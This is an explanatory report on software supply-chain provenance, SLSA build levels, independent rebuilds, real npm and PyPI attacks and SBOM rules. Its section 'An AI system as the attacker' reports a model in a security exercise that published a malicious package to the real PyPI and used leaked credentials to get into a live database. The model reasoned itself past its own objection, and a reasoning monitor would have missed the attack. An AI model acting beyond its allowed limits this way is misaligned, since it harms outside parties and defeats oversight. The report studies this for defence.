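| This file came out of run 1182 | Yes |
| The build used Tomas's repository and release.yml | Yes |
| The build started from commit 7ab3...04 | Yes, though the workflow may have changed files afterwards |
| The record lists everything the build used | No, listing dependencies is on a best-effort basis |
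| The eleven lines are correct and harmless | No |
| Tomas understood them, or anyone reviewed them | No |
| Ines or her agent wrote them | No |

Provenance can name the wrong commit, because some release workflows update the version number, save that as a new commit and then publish. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found provenance that named the commit that triggered the workflow instead of the one the package came from.

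### How a consumer checks the record

SLSA recommends first checking that the record is genuine. The company verifies the signature, confirms that the hash in the record matches its file, and checks that the builder is on its list of trusted platforms. It then compares the repository, workflow and other parameters with the ones it expected.

Without the comparison, the company could accept a malicious package. An attacker could copy Wardclock's repository, add malicious code, and build it on the same platform. The record would be valid but would name the attacker's repository, so the company has to know which repository is the right one.

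In the Go language, a package's name is the location of its repository. Elsewhere, the maintainer can publish where the package should come from, or users can accept the first version and check later ones for changes. Checking for changes too strictly can cause false alarms. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases and found that comparing the full signing identity raised an alarm for 125 of them. Most of these alarms were harmless, because the certificate names a branch or tag and many projects use a new tag for every release. Ignoring the branch and tag left 23 packages with alarms.

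Package registries do some provenance checks themselves. PyPI checks attestations at upload, and npm shows a warning on its website if the source commit or repository has disappeared. On npm, verifying a downloaded package's attestation is still a separate step for the user.

### What the build levels add

SLSA grades builds from 0 to 3. SLSA's *Build* page defines the levels as follows:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
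|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the platform built the package, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Catches mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The hosted platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build |

At both Level 2 and Level 3, a hosted platform produces authenticated provenance. The difference is what code running inside a build can reach. At Level 2, that code may be able to supply some fields of the record, get at the signing credentials, or affect other builds. At Level 3, the platform has to generate or verify the fields itself, with narrow exceptions, and guarantee that:

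- build steps can't reach the secrets used to sign provenance
- builds running at the same time can't influence each other
- a build can't leave anything behind that affects a later one
- a build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses

Suppose the testing tool that Wardclock's build runs receives a malicious update. At Level 2, the tool might steal the build's signing identity and use it for another package, or plant an altered file for the next build to pick up. Level 3 rules out both. The tool could still alter the Wardclock package during the current build, because the build itself runs the tool. Level 3 protects a build from outside interference, but SLSA explicitly doesn't require the platform to stop a project from running something risky.

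npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to a SLSA post about the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, in which malicious releases carried valid provenance. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by having a shared workflow do the build, which means trusting whoever controls that workflow. Neither level covers a malicious insider at the build platform.

### Records of review, and summaries of records

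The Source Track in SLSA version 1.2 covers how a commit came to be in the repository, which build provenance doesn't cover. The track has four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At Level 2, nobody can rewrite a protected branch's history, and the site hosting the repository issues a record of each change when it happens, including who made it. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the project's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of each change, including any edits made during review.

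Tomas could reach Level 3 alone. That would give the hospital good evidence that Wardclock's branch protection was on when he accepted the fix, but no evidence of how carefully he read the fix.

Checking all these records for every package is a lot of work, so SLSA also defines a verification summary. A trusted verifier examines the evidence and signs a short statement with the policy it applied, the result and the level reached. For a product with 200 packages, the company could check 200 summaries instead of several records per package, but it would depend on the verifier's judgment. It would still need one for every package, because a package's level doesn't cover its dependencies. The source levels that the specification lists for the summary stop at 3, so a project with two-person review has no standard way to show it there.

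### Rebuilding the package independently

Provenance requires trust in the original build platform. Someone who doesn't want to rely on that platform can build the same commit on different machines and compare the results. A byte-for-byte match is strong evidence that the original platform added nothing. The evidence is weaker if both builds downloaded the same compromised tool, since both would then contain the same tampering.

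A match also doesn't show whether the source is safe. Every faithful rebuild of Wardclock would contain the 1:30 mistake, and would also contain a backdoor if Tomas had approved one.

In Linux distributions, rebuilding a package from source commonly produces a byte-for-byte match. *AROMA+* (2026) puts the share for Debian and Linux at about 90% and describes Maven's efforts as still at an early stage. Debian has an advantage because it builds packages on its own machines and keeps the information needed to repeat the build. npm and PyPI receive finished files from maintainers, who build them in many different ways.

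Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest versions of 34,005 packages as of May 2026, using only information available to an outsider. They accepted three kinds of match: identical bytes, identical files in an archive with different timestamps or ordering, and files that differed only in parts that don't run, such as documentation. The results for packages without provenance were:

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Matches among completed rebuilds | Matches among all packages tried |
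|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The table counts all three kinds of match, so it overstates the byte-for-byte share. It also omits packages with no usable link to a public repository, which make up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. But a better tool would probably match more packages, so a failed rebuild is poor evidence of tampering.

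Rebuilds failed to match the published packages more often because of missing information about the original build than because of randomness in the build process. One Python package, for example, was originally built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that generates C code. The source didn't require that exact version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files. Randomness had only a small effect, since at least 93% of packages on every registry came out identical when the researchers built them twice. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites research in which timestamps inside the archives caused most failures in byte-for-byte comparisons on PyPI.

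Using the provenance record made little difference to the match rate. About 53% of npm packages with provenance matched, nearly twice the rate for those without it, but the rate for the same packages fell by only 1.5 percentage points when the researchers ignored the recorded commit and guessed it by other means. On the other registries, using the record changed the rate by between −0.9 and 3.6 points. Projects that adopt provenance evidently tend to have more orderly releases anyway. To make rebuilding routine, the record would also need to include the versions of the build tools and any changes the workflow made to the source.

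Google's OSS Rebuild service independently rebuilds packages, relying partly on build instructions prepared for individual packages. In a comparison on 600 popular packages, OSS Rebuild matched 26% and the researchers' own tool matched 55%. Neither tool could match 39% of the packages. The researchers acknowledge they may not have used OSS Rebuild to its full ability.

### How many packages have records, and who checks them

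Adoption of provenance looks low or fairly high depending on which packages a study counts. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest version of every package they listed on four registries and found provenance for 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Many of those packages haven't had a release in years. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026 and found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Each group had only a little over a hundred packages, so the true shares could be several points higher or lower.

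In samples that overlapped with those, 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. On crates.io, 13% had a record of trusted publishing, which names the repository and commit but isn't a signed attestation. Sigstore signatures were present on 5.9% of sampled RubyGems releases and 0.1% of sampled Maven Central releases.

According to PyPI (2025), 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation, and over 20% came through trusted publishing. A Python Developer Tooling Handbook summary of a May 2026 packaging summit reports that adoption of trusted publishing had risen from about 10% to about 30%.

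Even a rate of 51.4% leaves most products with at least one package that lacks provenance. The medication scheduler depends on four packages. If each independently had a 51.4% chance of having provenance, all four would have it only 7% of the time, so the company couldn't simply refuse every package without a record.

There seems to be no count of how many people verify these records. The closest figure is from Santos-Grueiro, who found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn on an optional setting in pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages. The setting refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. It only ranks the kinds of evidence and doesn't check that the provenance names the right repository.

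It can also block legitimate releases, which gives developers a reason to leave such checks off. With the setting on, pnpm 10.29.3 failed to install 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages, 14 of them because of one release of semver, a package for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had fixed a security flaw in an old version and published the fix by hand, without provenance. Of the repositories that use the setting, 37.1% have made exceptions to it.

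Coding agents are unlikely to verify packages, since the assistants in Shan's experiment never verified a signature. It would be better to build the check into the installer. Python's new lock file, a list of the exact packages a project uses, can store attestation data for each one. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that people using the lock file would notice if an attacker uploaded a release directly, provided the project normally published with attestations.

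### Joining build records to authorship records

SLSA's build provenance has no standard field for AI authorship or agent sessions. The Source Track suits this information better because its records cover who contributed to a change. However, SLSA leaves the detailed format to each hosting site, and its example records don't include AI use. A working group of the TODO Group (2026), which brings together companies' open-source offices, listed details that existing records may miss, including the model, the instructions it followed and the level of human review.

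Small projects have proposed their own formats. Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026) is a draft in-toto predicate that labels a commit as human, AI-assisted or AI-autonomous, and has fields for the human share of the work and for the model. Patchwork, a tool for auditing agents, links a summary of an agent session to a commit's hash. Neither format is an adopted standard, so an ordinary verifier couldn't interpret them.

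Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* suggests copying Assisted-by trailers into the build record under a custom field name, on the grounds that consumers will ignore a field they don't recognize. However, verifiers may reject the package instead, because the field would be one of the build's external parameters, and SLSA advises verifiers to reject packages with external parameters they don't recognize. Putting the trailers in a separate statement about the same commit would avoid the conflict.

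The commit's hash is the obvious link between the two kinds of record. Wardclock's build record names commit 7ab3...04, so a signed authorship record for that commit would let an investigator get from the hospital's file to the agent's session. In practice, this would take several changes:

- The authorship record has to name the final commit, so after a squash a tool has to update it before the build starts.
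- A party that users trust has to sign it. The hosting site is a good candidate, because it already records each change at the time of the merge.
- Tools have to agree on the meaning of terms such as "AI-assisted".
- Registries have to make the record easy to find, and installers have to check it.
- The public record should leave out prompts and transcripts, and instead carry a hash that an authorized investigator can match to a private copy.

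Projects like Tomas's could start more simply, by requiring every pull request to state whether the contributor used AI. SLSA allows a hosting site to include a project's own properties in a source summary if the site enforces the corresponding rule, so a property could show that this requirement was in force. That property would show that Ines had answered the question, but not that her answer was true.

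## What have supply-chain compromises shown about provenance records?

Build records can expose a malicious release that someone published outside a project's usual pipeline, but not one that an attacker sent through that pipeline. Two large attacks on npm in 2026, on TanStack in May and on keyv and related packages in August, produced malicious packages with valid records. The records were accurate, but an attacker had got into the build in one case and the source code in the other. Most of the recent attacks of this kind abused credentials and pipelines and did not depend on AI-written code.

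For each case, it helps to ask what people trusted, what the records said, what revealed the attack, and what would have stopped it.

### xz Utils: a trusted maintainer turned hostile

xz Utils is a compression package that most Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was short of time when a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending good patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 published two releases with a backdoor that could have let an attacker take control of servers.

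Users trusted a maintainer, Jia Tan, whose credentials were genuine. Jia Tan had the kind of track record that often counts for more than a legal name in open source. The release archives also had valid signatures, but they contained a small piece of the attack that was missing from the Git repository. The rest of the attack was in the repository, disguised as test data.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. He reported it on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in everyday use.

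If a hosted platform had built the xz releases from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to publicly commit the part of the backdoor that was missing from it. That might have been enough to stop the attack, though someone who had spent more than two years gaining trust could probably have disguised that part too. Requiring a second trusted person to approve every change would have been a bigger obstacle, but xz had only two maintainers, and Jia Tan was one of them.

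### Shai-Hulud: stolen credentials

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. ReversingLabs, the security firm that reported it to GitHub on 14 September, found that it had used compromised maintainer accounts to infect hundreds of packages, which together had millions of downloads. npm required only a maintainer's credentials to publish a new version of a package, so the worm could publish versions under the names of people who knew nothing about them.

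A release uploaded this way normally has no build record. That is suspicious if the package's earlier releases had one, but most npm packages have never had one, so for them a missing record is not a sign of compromise.

The March 2026 attack on axios, a popular package for making web requests, shows that provenance records can help identify malicious releases. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the attacker published the malicious versions by hand with a stolen token, and that the missing provenance was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

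In spring 2026, an exposed token led to malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, and Telnyx, a communications package, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimated from the package's normal download rate that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

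In response to Shai-Hulud, GitHub planned to require two-factor authentication for publishing from a developer's own machine, limit tokens to a seven-day lifespan, and encourage trusted publishing. These are sensible defenses against stolen tokens, but they also make the release pipeline a more attractive target.

### TanStack: a clean source and a compromised build

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, without stealing an npm token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that npm accepted the packages through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing link, and that the publishing workflow had not changed. Two separations had failed: a build that ran an outsider's code could affect a later release build, and code inside the release build could reach the identity TanStack used for publishing.

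The malicious packages' build records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a company that carefully compared them with the values it expected would have accepted the packages.

The compromised TanStack npm packages had validly signed provenance, but SLSA said it met only Build Level 2, the highest level that npm's built-in provenance reaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* had reported a statement by the security firm StepSecurity that the provenance met Level 3, which made the attack sound like a failure of the strictest build standard. The isolation that Level 3 requires would have blocked the route the attacker used.

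Although SLSA has a reputation to defend, its argument follows directly from its published requirements. The confusion is understandable, because a valid signature doesn't show how well the platform isolates its builds. Users have to know what the platform named in the record guarantees. Level 3 also wouldn't have corrected the workflow setting that first let an outsider's code run with the project's privileges. SLSA treats such settings as outside its scope and warns that they can expose projects to other attacks, including theft of publishing credentials.

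The clearest warning was in the build platform's logs, which recorded that both runs that published malicious packages had failed. The malicious code had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but new versions still appeared on npm. SLSA's standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but a project can monitor this itself.

The timeline in traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's own account, suggests that such monitoring could have alerted TanStack nearly half an hour before an outside researcher did. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages reached npm, and an alert at that point would have come more than five minutes before the second batch. TanStack had no such alert. It also couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions itself, because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. It had to wait for npm's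 security staff.

A more careful attacker would not have triggered an alert for failed runs. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports TanStack's view that the attack could have gone undetected for much longer if it hadn't broken the tests.

Requiring a second reviewer wouldn't have helped either, because the release builds started from ordinary changes and the malicious code never entered the main branch. An independent rebuild would have produced a different package, since it wouldn't have used the compromised build environment. But many npm rebuilds fail to match for harmless reasons, so a mismatch is a strong warning only for packages whose rebuilds usually match.

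Companies that used the packages then had to find out whether the attack had spread into their own products. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit the same day. Mandiant, an outside security firm, began investigating there on 1 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. If Wardclock had been one of the 42 packages, the maker of the hospital's medication software would also have had to check its product.

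### ChainDrop: a clean build and a compromised source

TanStack's build was compromised even though its source code was clean. The first stage of ChainDrop, on 4 August 2026, instead used a clean build process to publish malicious source code. An attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the data-storage package keyv and several related packages. The attacker committed malicious code to Wray's repositories and created new releases, which the projects' own workflows then built, signed and published. Cycode says it is still unconfirmed how the attacker got into the account.

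Eleven packages went out this way, including keyv, which users download more than 150 million times a week. They contained a worm that stole credentials from the machines where people installed them and used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. Likhith counted 444 affected packages and 2,212 versions by that evening. Muncaster (2026) reported more than 430 packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. Download counts include safe versions, so they don't show how many people received an infected one.

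The provenance for the malicious keyv release named the commit that the attacker had pushed. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, states that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity". A Level 3 platform would have issued an equally valid record, and an independent rebuild could have matched the malicious package. The record was still useful afterwards because it identified the bad commit and the run that published the package.

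The malicious commits had Wray's name but no signature, which Likhith takes as a sign that the attacker used a stolen token or session rather than Wray's normal setup. The package differed from the last test release only by two added files and an edited settings file. Anyone comparing the two would probably have noticed the changes, but the attacker had hidden the additions among routine version updates.

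The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the keyv release, and npm restored a safe version about an hour after that. A rule requiring a second person's approval could have stopped the attack at the first commit, provided the stolen account couldn't switch the rule off. Wardclock has no second person to approve changes, so anyone who took over Tomas's GitHub account could publish a malicious version with a provenance record that correctly listed his repository, his workflow and the commit.

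After ChainDrop, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) recommended provenance controls where they are available. Such controls would help against releases like those of axios, but they would have accepted the first eleven packages in ChainDrop.

### Trust tied to a name

An attack on Red Hat's npm packages, reported on 1 June 2026, shows what users can miss if they check only that a provenance record is valid. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes more than 30 packages that passed every check. The attack left the protected main branch untouched. npm's trusted publishing recognized the workflow by its file name on any branch, and the provenance accurately recorded that the packages came from a throwaway branch.

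Comparing the branch in the provenance record with the expected one would have exposed the attack. But branches and tags also cause most of the false alarms, so users have good reason to ignore the branch. It would be better for projects to restrict which branches can publish than to leave every user to check.

A flaw in npm's trusted publishing became public in October 2026. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the security company Bloom Security found npm tied its trust to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. If someone else can take over the name, they can also gain the right to publish without stealing a credential or breaking into a build. A record that names the expected repository is then weak evidence that the expected people control it.

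More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. Together they had over 10 million downloads, an average of about 7,000 each, so most were probably minor. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. It is not established whether anyone had exploited it.

### Where AI came into these attacks

ChainDrop also targeted coding tools. The attacker added settings to the keyv repository that would run malicious code when someone opened a copy of it in VS Code or started a Claude Code session in it. Package provenance doesn't protect against this, because the victim doesn't have to install a package. A developer who downloaded the source to investigate the attack could have triggered the malicious code.

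Agents can also spread an attack by installing packages. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine. Bloom sells protection against this problem, and its figures don't show how many of the packages users had asked for. But 350 a month is about one every two hours on average, and the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for longer than that. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing a package affected by the October flaw, though being affected doesn't mean the package was malicious.

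There is much less evidence that attackers needed AI to write their malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written one of Shai-Hulud's scripts, citing its comments and emojis. Those are weak clues for the same reasons that detectors of AI-written code are unreliable. TanStack's attacker copied part of the code from earlier published work, including the comment that credited its author. AI may well make such attacks easier and more frequent, but these attackers succeeded because they obtained credentials or got into a pipeline, and handwritten code would have worked as well.

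The TanStack attacker also used a false AI label, making the malicious commit under the name "claude" with an invented GitHub address. The label isn't evidence that Claude wrote the code, and TanStack reported that the identity was fabricated.

### An AI system as the attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack by an AI system. In a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It found instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI registry.

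Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. In July, Anthropic regarded this and two similar incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judging the model's behavior misaligned because its reasoning was biased and it had acted recklessly.

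The revision is based on experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this of 1% of them. Adding hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change what the model did. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. This is a company's assessment of its own model, and METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, has agreed to investigate separately.

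PyPI's users had trusted a name, and the package had no earlier releases to compare it with. A build record wouldn't have helped, because the model could have created its own repository and obtained a valid record. PyPI detected that the package was malicious, but the evidence that an AI had uploaded it was in Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic found that evidence in July while reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had begun the review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

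The transcript made it possible to identify the uploader but also contained misleading explanations. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found it would have missed this attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. An investigator with a full session log should therefore give more weight to the recorded actions than to the model's reasons for them.

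### What would have helped

Waiting a few days before installing a new version would have protected users from most of these attacks. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions after 2 hours 32 minutes and the Telnyx ones after 3 hours 42 minutes. Outsiders noticed the TanStack and keyv attacks within an hour. PyPI now recommends such a wait and gives three days as an example. A wait that short would not have helped with xz, which went undetected for 34 days.

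Even if everyone waited to install new releases, security companies would still discover many of the attacks, because they scan new packages as soon as they appear, as the Mythos 5 case shows. Discovery might be slower with fewer reports from users, who sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two common updating tools, skip the waiting period for security updates by default.

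TanStack identified a weakness in trusted publishing, which lets any code running in an authorized workflow publish without further review. Having a person approve each release would address this. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged release, one awaiting permission to go public, only after malware scanning is complete. Approval would help against a stolen GitHub account only if it required something the attacker didn't have, such as a separate login with a hardware key.

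The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, considers publishing by hand with strong authentication the most secure choice for many projects, especially security-critical ones with a few trusted maintainers. This avoids the build pipeline but gives up the build record, so users lose the signal that exposed the axios attack. Staged releases are probably the better compromise because they keep the build record and still have a person decide whether to publish.

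Attackers also target the people who approve releases. Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer's blog, describes a campaign to trick the maintainers of some of the most widely used JavaScript packages into installing fake software.

The table shows whether each control would probably have protected users, assuming that somebody had applied it properly.

| Case | Comparing the build record with expectations | Level 3 build | Second person approves source changes | Person approves each release | Three-day wait |
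|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | Partly, by forcing all the code into the repository | No | Possibly | No, the attacker was a maintainer | No |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Only if earlier releases had records | No | No | Yes, if approval needed a separate login | Probably |
| TanStack | No | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| ChainDrop, first eleven packages | No | No | Yes, if the stolen account couldn't turn the rule off | Yes, if approval needed a separate login | Yes |
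| October trusted-publishing flaw | Only with the repository's permanent ID | No | No | Probably | Only if someone noticed in time |
| Mythos 5 package | No | No | No | No, the model controlled the account | Yes |

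## What do SBOM rules require, and do they record AI authorship?

SBOM rules require a list of the components in a product. Neither the main international guidance nor the EU's law calls for recording whether an AI wrote any of them. In the United States, makers of some medical devices have to supply an SBOM, but for ordinary federal purchases each agency decides whether to ask for one. In the European Union, most makers of software and connected products will have to draw one up from December 2027, though it needs to cover only direct dependencies. Tools that generate SBOMs often miss components, and code that an AI agent wrote in place of a package usually doesn't appear in the SBOM.

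### What an SBOM holds and how companies use it

The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. In simplified SPDX form, the company that makes the hospital's medication software might list Wardclock like this:

```
name:              wardclock
SPDXID:            SPDXRef-wardclock
versionInfo:       2.4.1
supplier:          Person: Tomas
licenseDeclared:   MIT
checksum:          SHA256  9f2c...e1
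externalRefs:      purl  pkg:pypi/wardclock@2.4.1

relationship:      SPDXRef-message-reader
                   DEPENDS_ON  SPDXRef-wardclock
```

The purl, or package URL, is a standard identifier that combines a package's registry, name and version. The relationship at the end shows why Wardclock is in the product.

Suppose a researcher finds that an attacker can crash Wardclock 2.4.1 with a specially written timestamp. Once a vulnerability database lists the flaw, the company can search the SBOMs of all its products for that version's purl. It finds the scheduler and sees that Wardclock came in through the message reader, which may also need an update. The company can then tell customers whether the flaw affects the product by publishing an advisory in a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). If the scheduler never passes outside messages to the faulty function, the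 hospital can leave its server as it is.

The search works best with an exact version. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, looked up setuptools, a Python packaging tool, in one such database. Version 77.0.3 had two known vulnerabilities, but a search without a version number returned six.

Such a search might never find the 1:30 mistake, because vulnerability databases list security flaws, and a fault that makes a dose due an hour early is a security flaw only if an attacker can exploit it.

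### Seventeen fields and none for AI

NTIA's *The Minimum Elements*, which a US Commerce Department agency published in July 2021, set out seven fields. On 29 July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and 17 partner organizations replaced them with 17:

| 2026 field | 2021 equivalent | Example for Wardclock |
|---|---|---|
| Component producer | Supplier name | Tomas |
| Component name | Component name | wardclock |
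| Component version | Version of the component | 2.4.1 |
| Component identifiers | Other unique identifiers | The purl |
| Component dependency relationship | Dependency relationship | The message reader needs Wardclock |
| Component hash value | None | 9f2c...e1 |
| Component hash algorithm | None | SHA-256 |
| Component license | None | MIT |
| SBOM author | Author of SBOM data | The scheduler's maker |
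| SBOM timestamp | Timestamp | When the company last changed the list |
| SBOM author signature | None | The company's digital signature |
| SBOM data format name | None | SPDX |
| SBOM data format version | None | 2.3 |
| SBOM generation context | None | Before, during or after the build |
| SBOM tool name | None | The program that made the list |
| SBOM tool version | None | That program's version |
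| SBOM version | None | 1.0 for the first edition |

"Producer" replaced "supplier" because people had disagreed over whether a distributor counted as a supplier. The 2021 document specified only top-level dependencies, whereas under the new one an SBOM should list every component, including transitive dependencies. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

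None of the 17 fields shows whether a person or an AI wrote the component. The producer field comes closest, but it names whoever is responsible for the package, so it would name Tomas even if an agent had written all of Wardclock. When nobody can identify the producer, the SBOM's author should mark the component's provenance as unknown, but that isn't evidence that an AI wrote it. An AI tool could appear under "SBOM tool name", but only for compiling the SBOM.

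The identifiers field could lead indirectly to a record of AI authorship, because it may include a commit hash. The hospital could use that hash to find the commit behind the release, and from there the earlier commit with Ines's disclosure trailer, if she left it in. SPDX also has an optional annotations section where a vendor could mention AI, but without agreed wording, other companies' tools couldn't reliably search for such mentions.

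### An inventory of an AI system is a different record

For AI software, CISA refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The reasoning behind that guidance goes back to at least 2023, when CISA argued that SBOMs should include AI models and their data because AI is software (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026).

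The G7 guidance lists 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. None of the elements is for AI-written code.

If the company added a model to its scheduler to predict which patients will miss a dose, an SBOM for AI would include who produced the model, how they trained it, and where the training data came from. It would add no information about Wardclock, which contains no model, even though an agent wrote part of it. Conversely, if people wrote all the code around the prediction model, the SBOM for AI would still describe the model, but a record of AI authorship would have no AI-written code to list.

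The guidance addresses artificially generated material only for synthetic data, where it suggests recording the methods used to create it. A similar element for code would not be a strange addition. The working group also considered an element for how autonomously an AI system makes decisions, but left it out because countries may handle this differently. That element would have described what the product does in use, so it wouldn't have covered an agent that wrote the product's code.

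Like CISA's list, the G7 guidance is voluntary. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 guidance to change as AI develops.

### Which rules are binding in the United States

Federal policy on SBOMs began with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, which led to the original seven fields. The White House budget office then issued two memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the memoranda told agencies to obtain attestations from suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. An attestation here is a company's own statement that it follows secure development practices. It is much broader than a build attestation, which covers one package.

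*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), also known as M-26-05, rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. Vought, the budget office's director, calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now chooses whether its contracts require a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. The agency that runs veterans' hospitals could therefore demand an SBOM for the medication scheduler while another agency bought the same product without one. The executive order itself remained in effect as of June, according to Morgan Lewis.

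Medical devices have a stricter rule. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for a "cyber device" to provide an SBOM covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. These categories are based on how the company obtained a component, and each could include code written by AI. The rule applies to the scheduler only if it counts as a cyber device.

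For connected vehicles, the Commerce Department proposed that importers and manufacturers submit an SBOM or a hardware equivalent every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule requires them only to certify that they have investigated their supply chains and to keep evidence. The department can ask to see this evidence, and an SBOM is one acceptable form.

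### What the European Union will require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires SBOMs from manufacturers of "products with digital elements" in general, including software sold on its own. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline as of August 2026. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

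The act requires less than CISA's list recommends. An SBOM that lists only the scheduler's direct dependency, the message reader, could satisfy the minimum and leave out Wardclock. The company would have to show the SBOM to a market surveillance authority that needed it to check compliance, but could decide not to give it to the hospital. A product on the market before the deadline needs an SBOM only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. The act also excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulations, and the scheduler could be one of them.

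The act mostly doesn't apply to volunteers like Tomas. Publishing open-source software doesn't count as a commercial activity if the maker earns no money from it. The act also doesn't apply to people like Ines who contribute code to someone else's open-source project. The company that builds Wardclock into a paid product has to document it.

The act has a separate category for open-source software stewards, which are organizations, such as some foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The SBOM duty applies to manufacturers, while stewards have lighter obligations and face no administrative fines for breaking them. Tomas couldn't be a steward, because only legal persons such as companies and foundations qualify.

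This division is fair to volunteers, but it means the people legally required to list Wardclock have no special knowledge of how it was written. If the law required them to report AI authorship, they would have to ask Tomas, who would not be obliged to reply.

### How accurate are real SBOMs?

Recent measurements don't support CISA's argument for removing an allowance for mistakes, which is that tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data.

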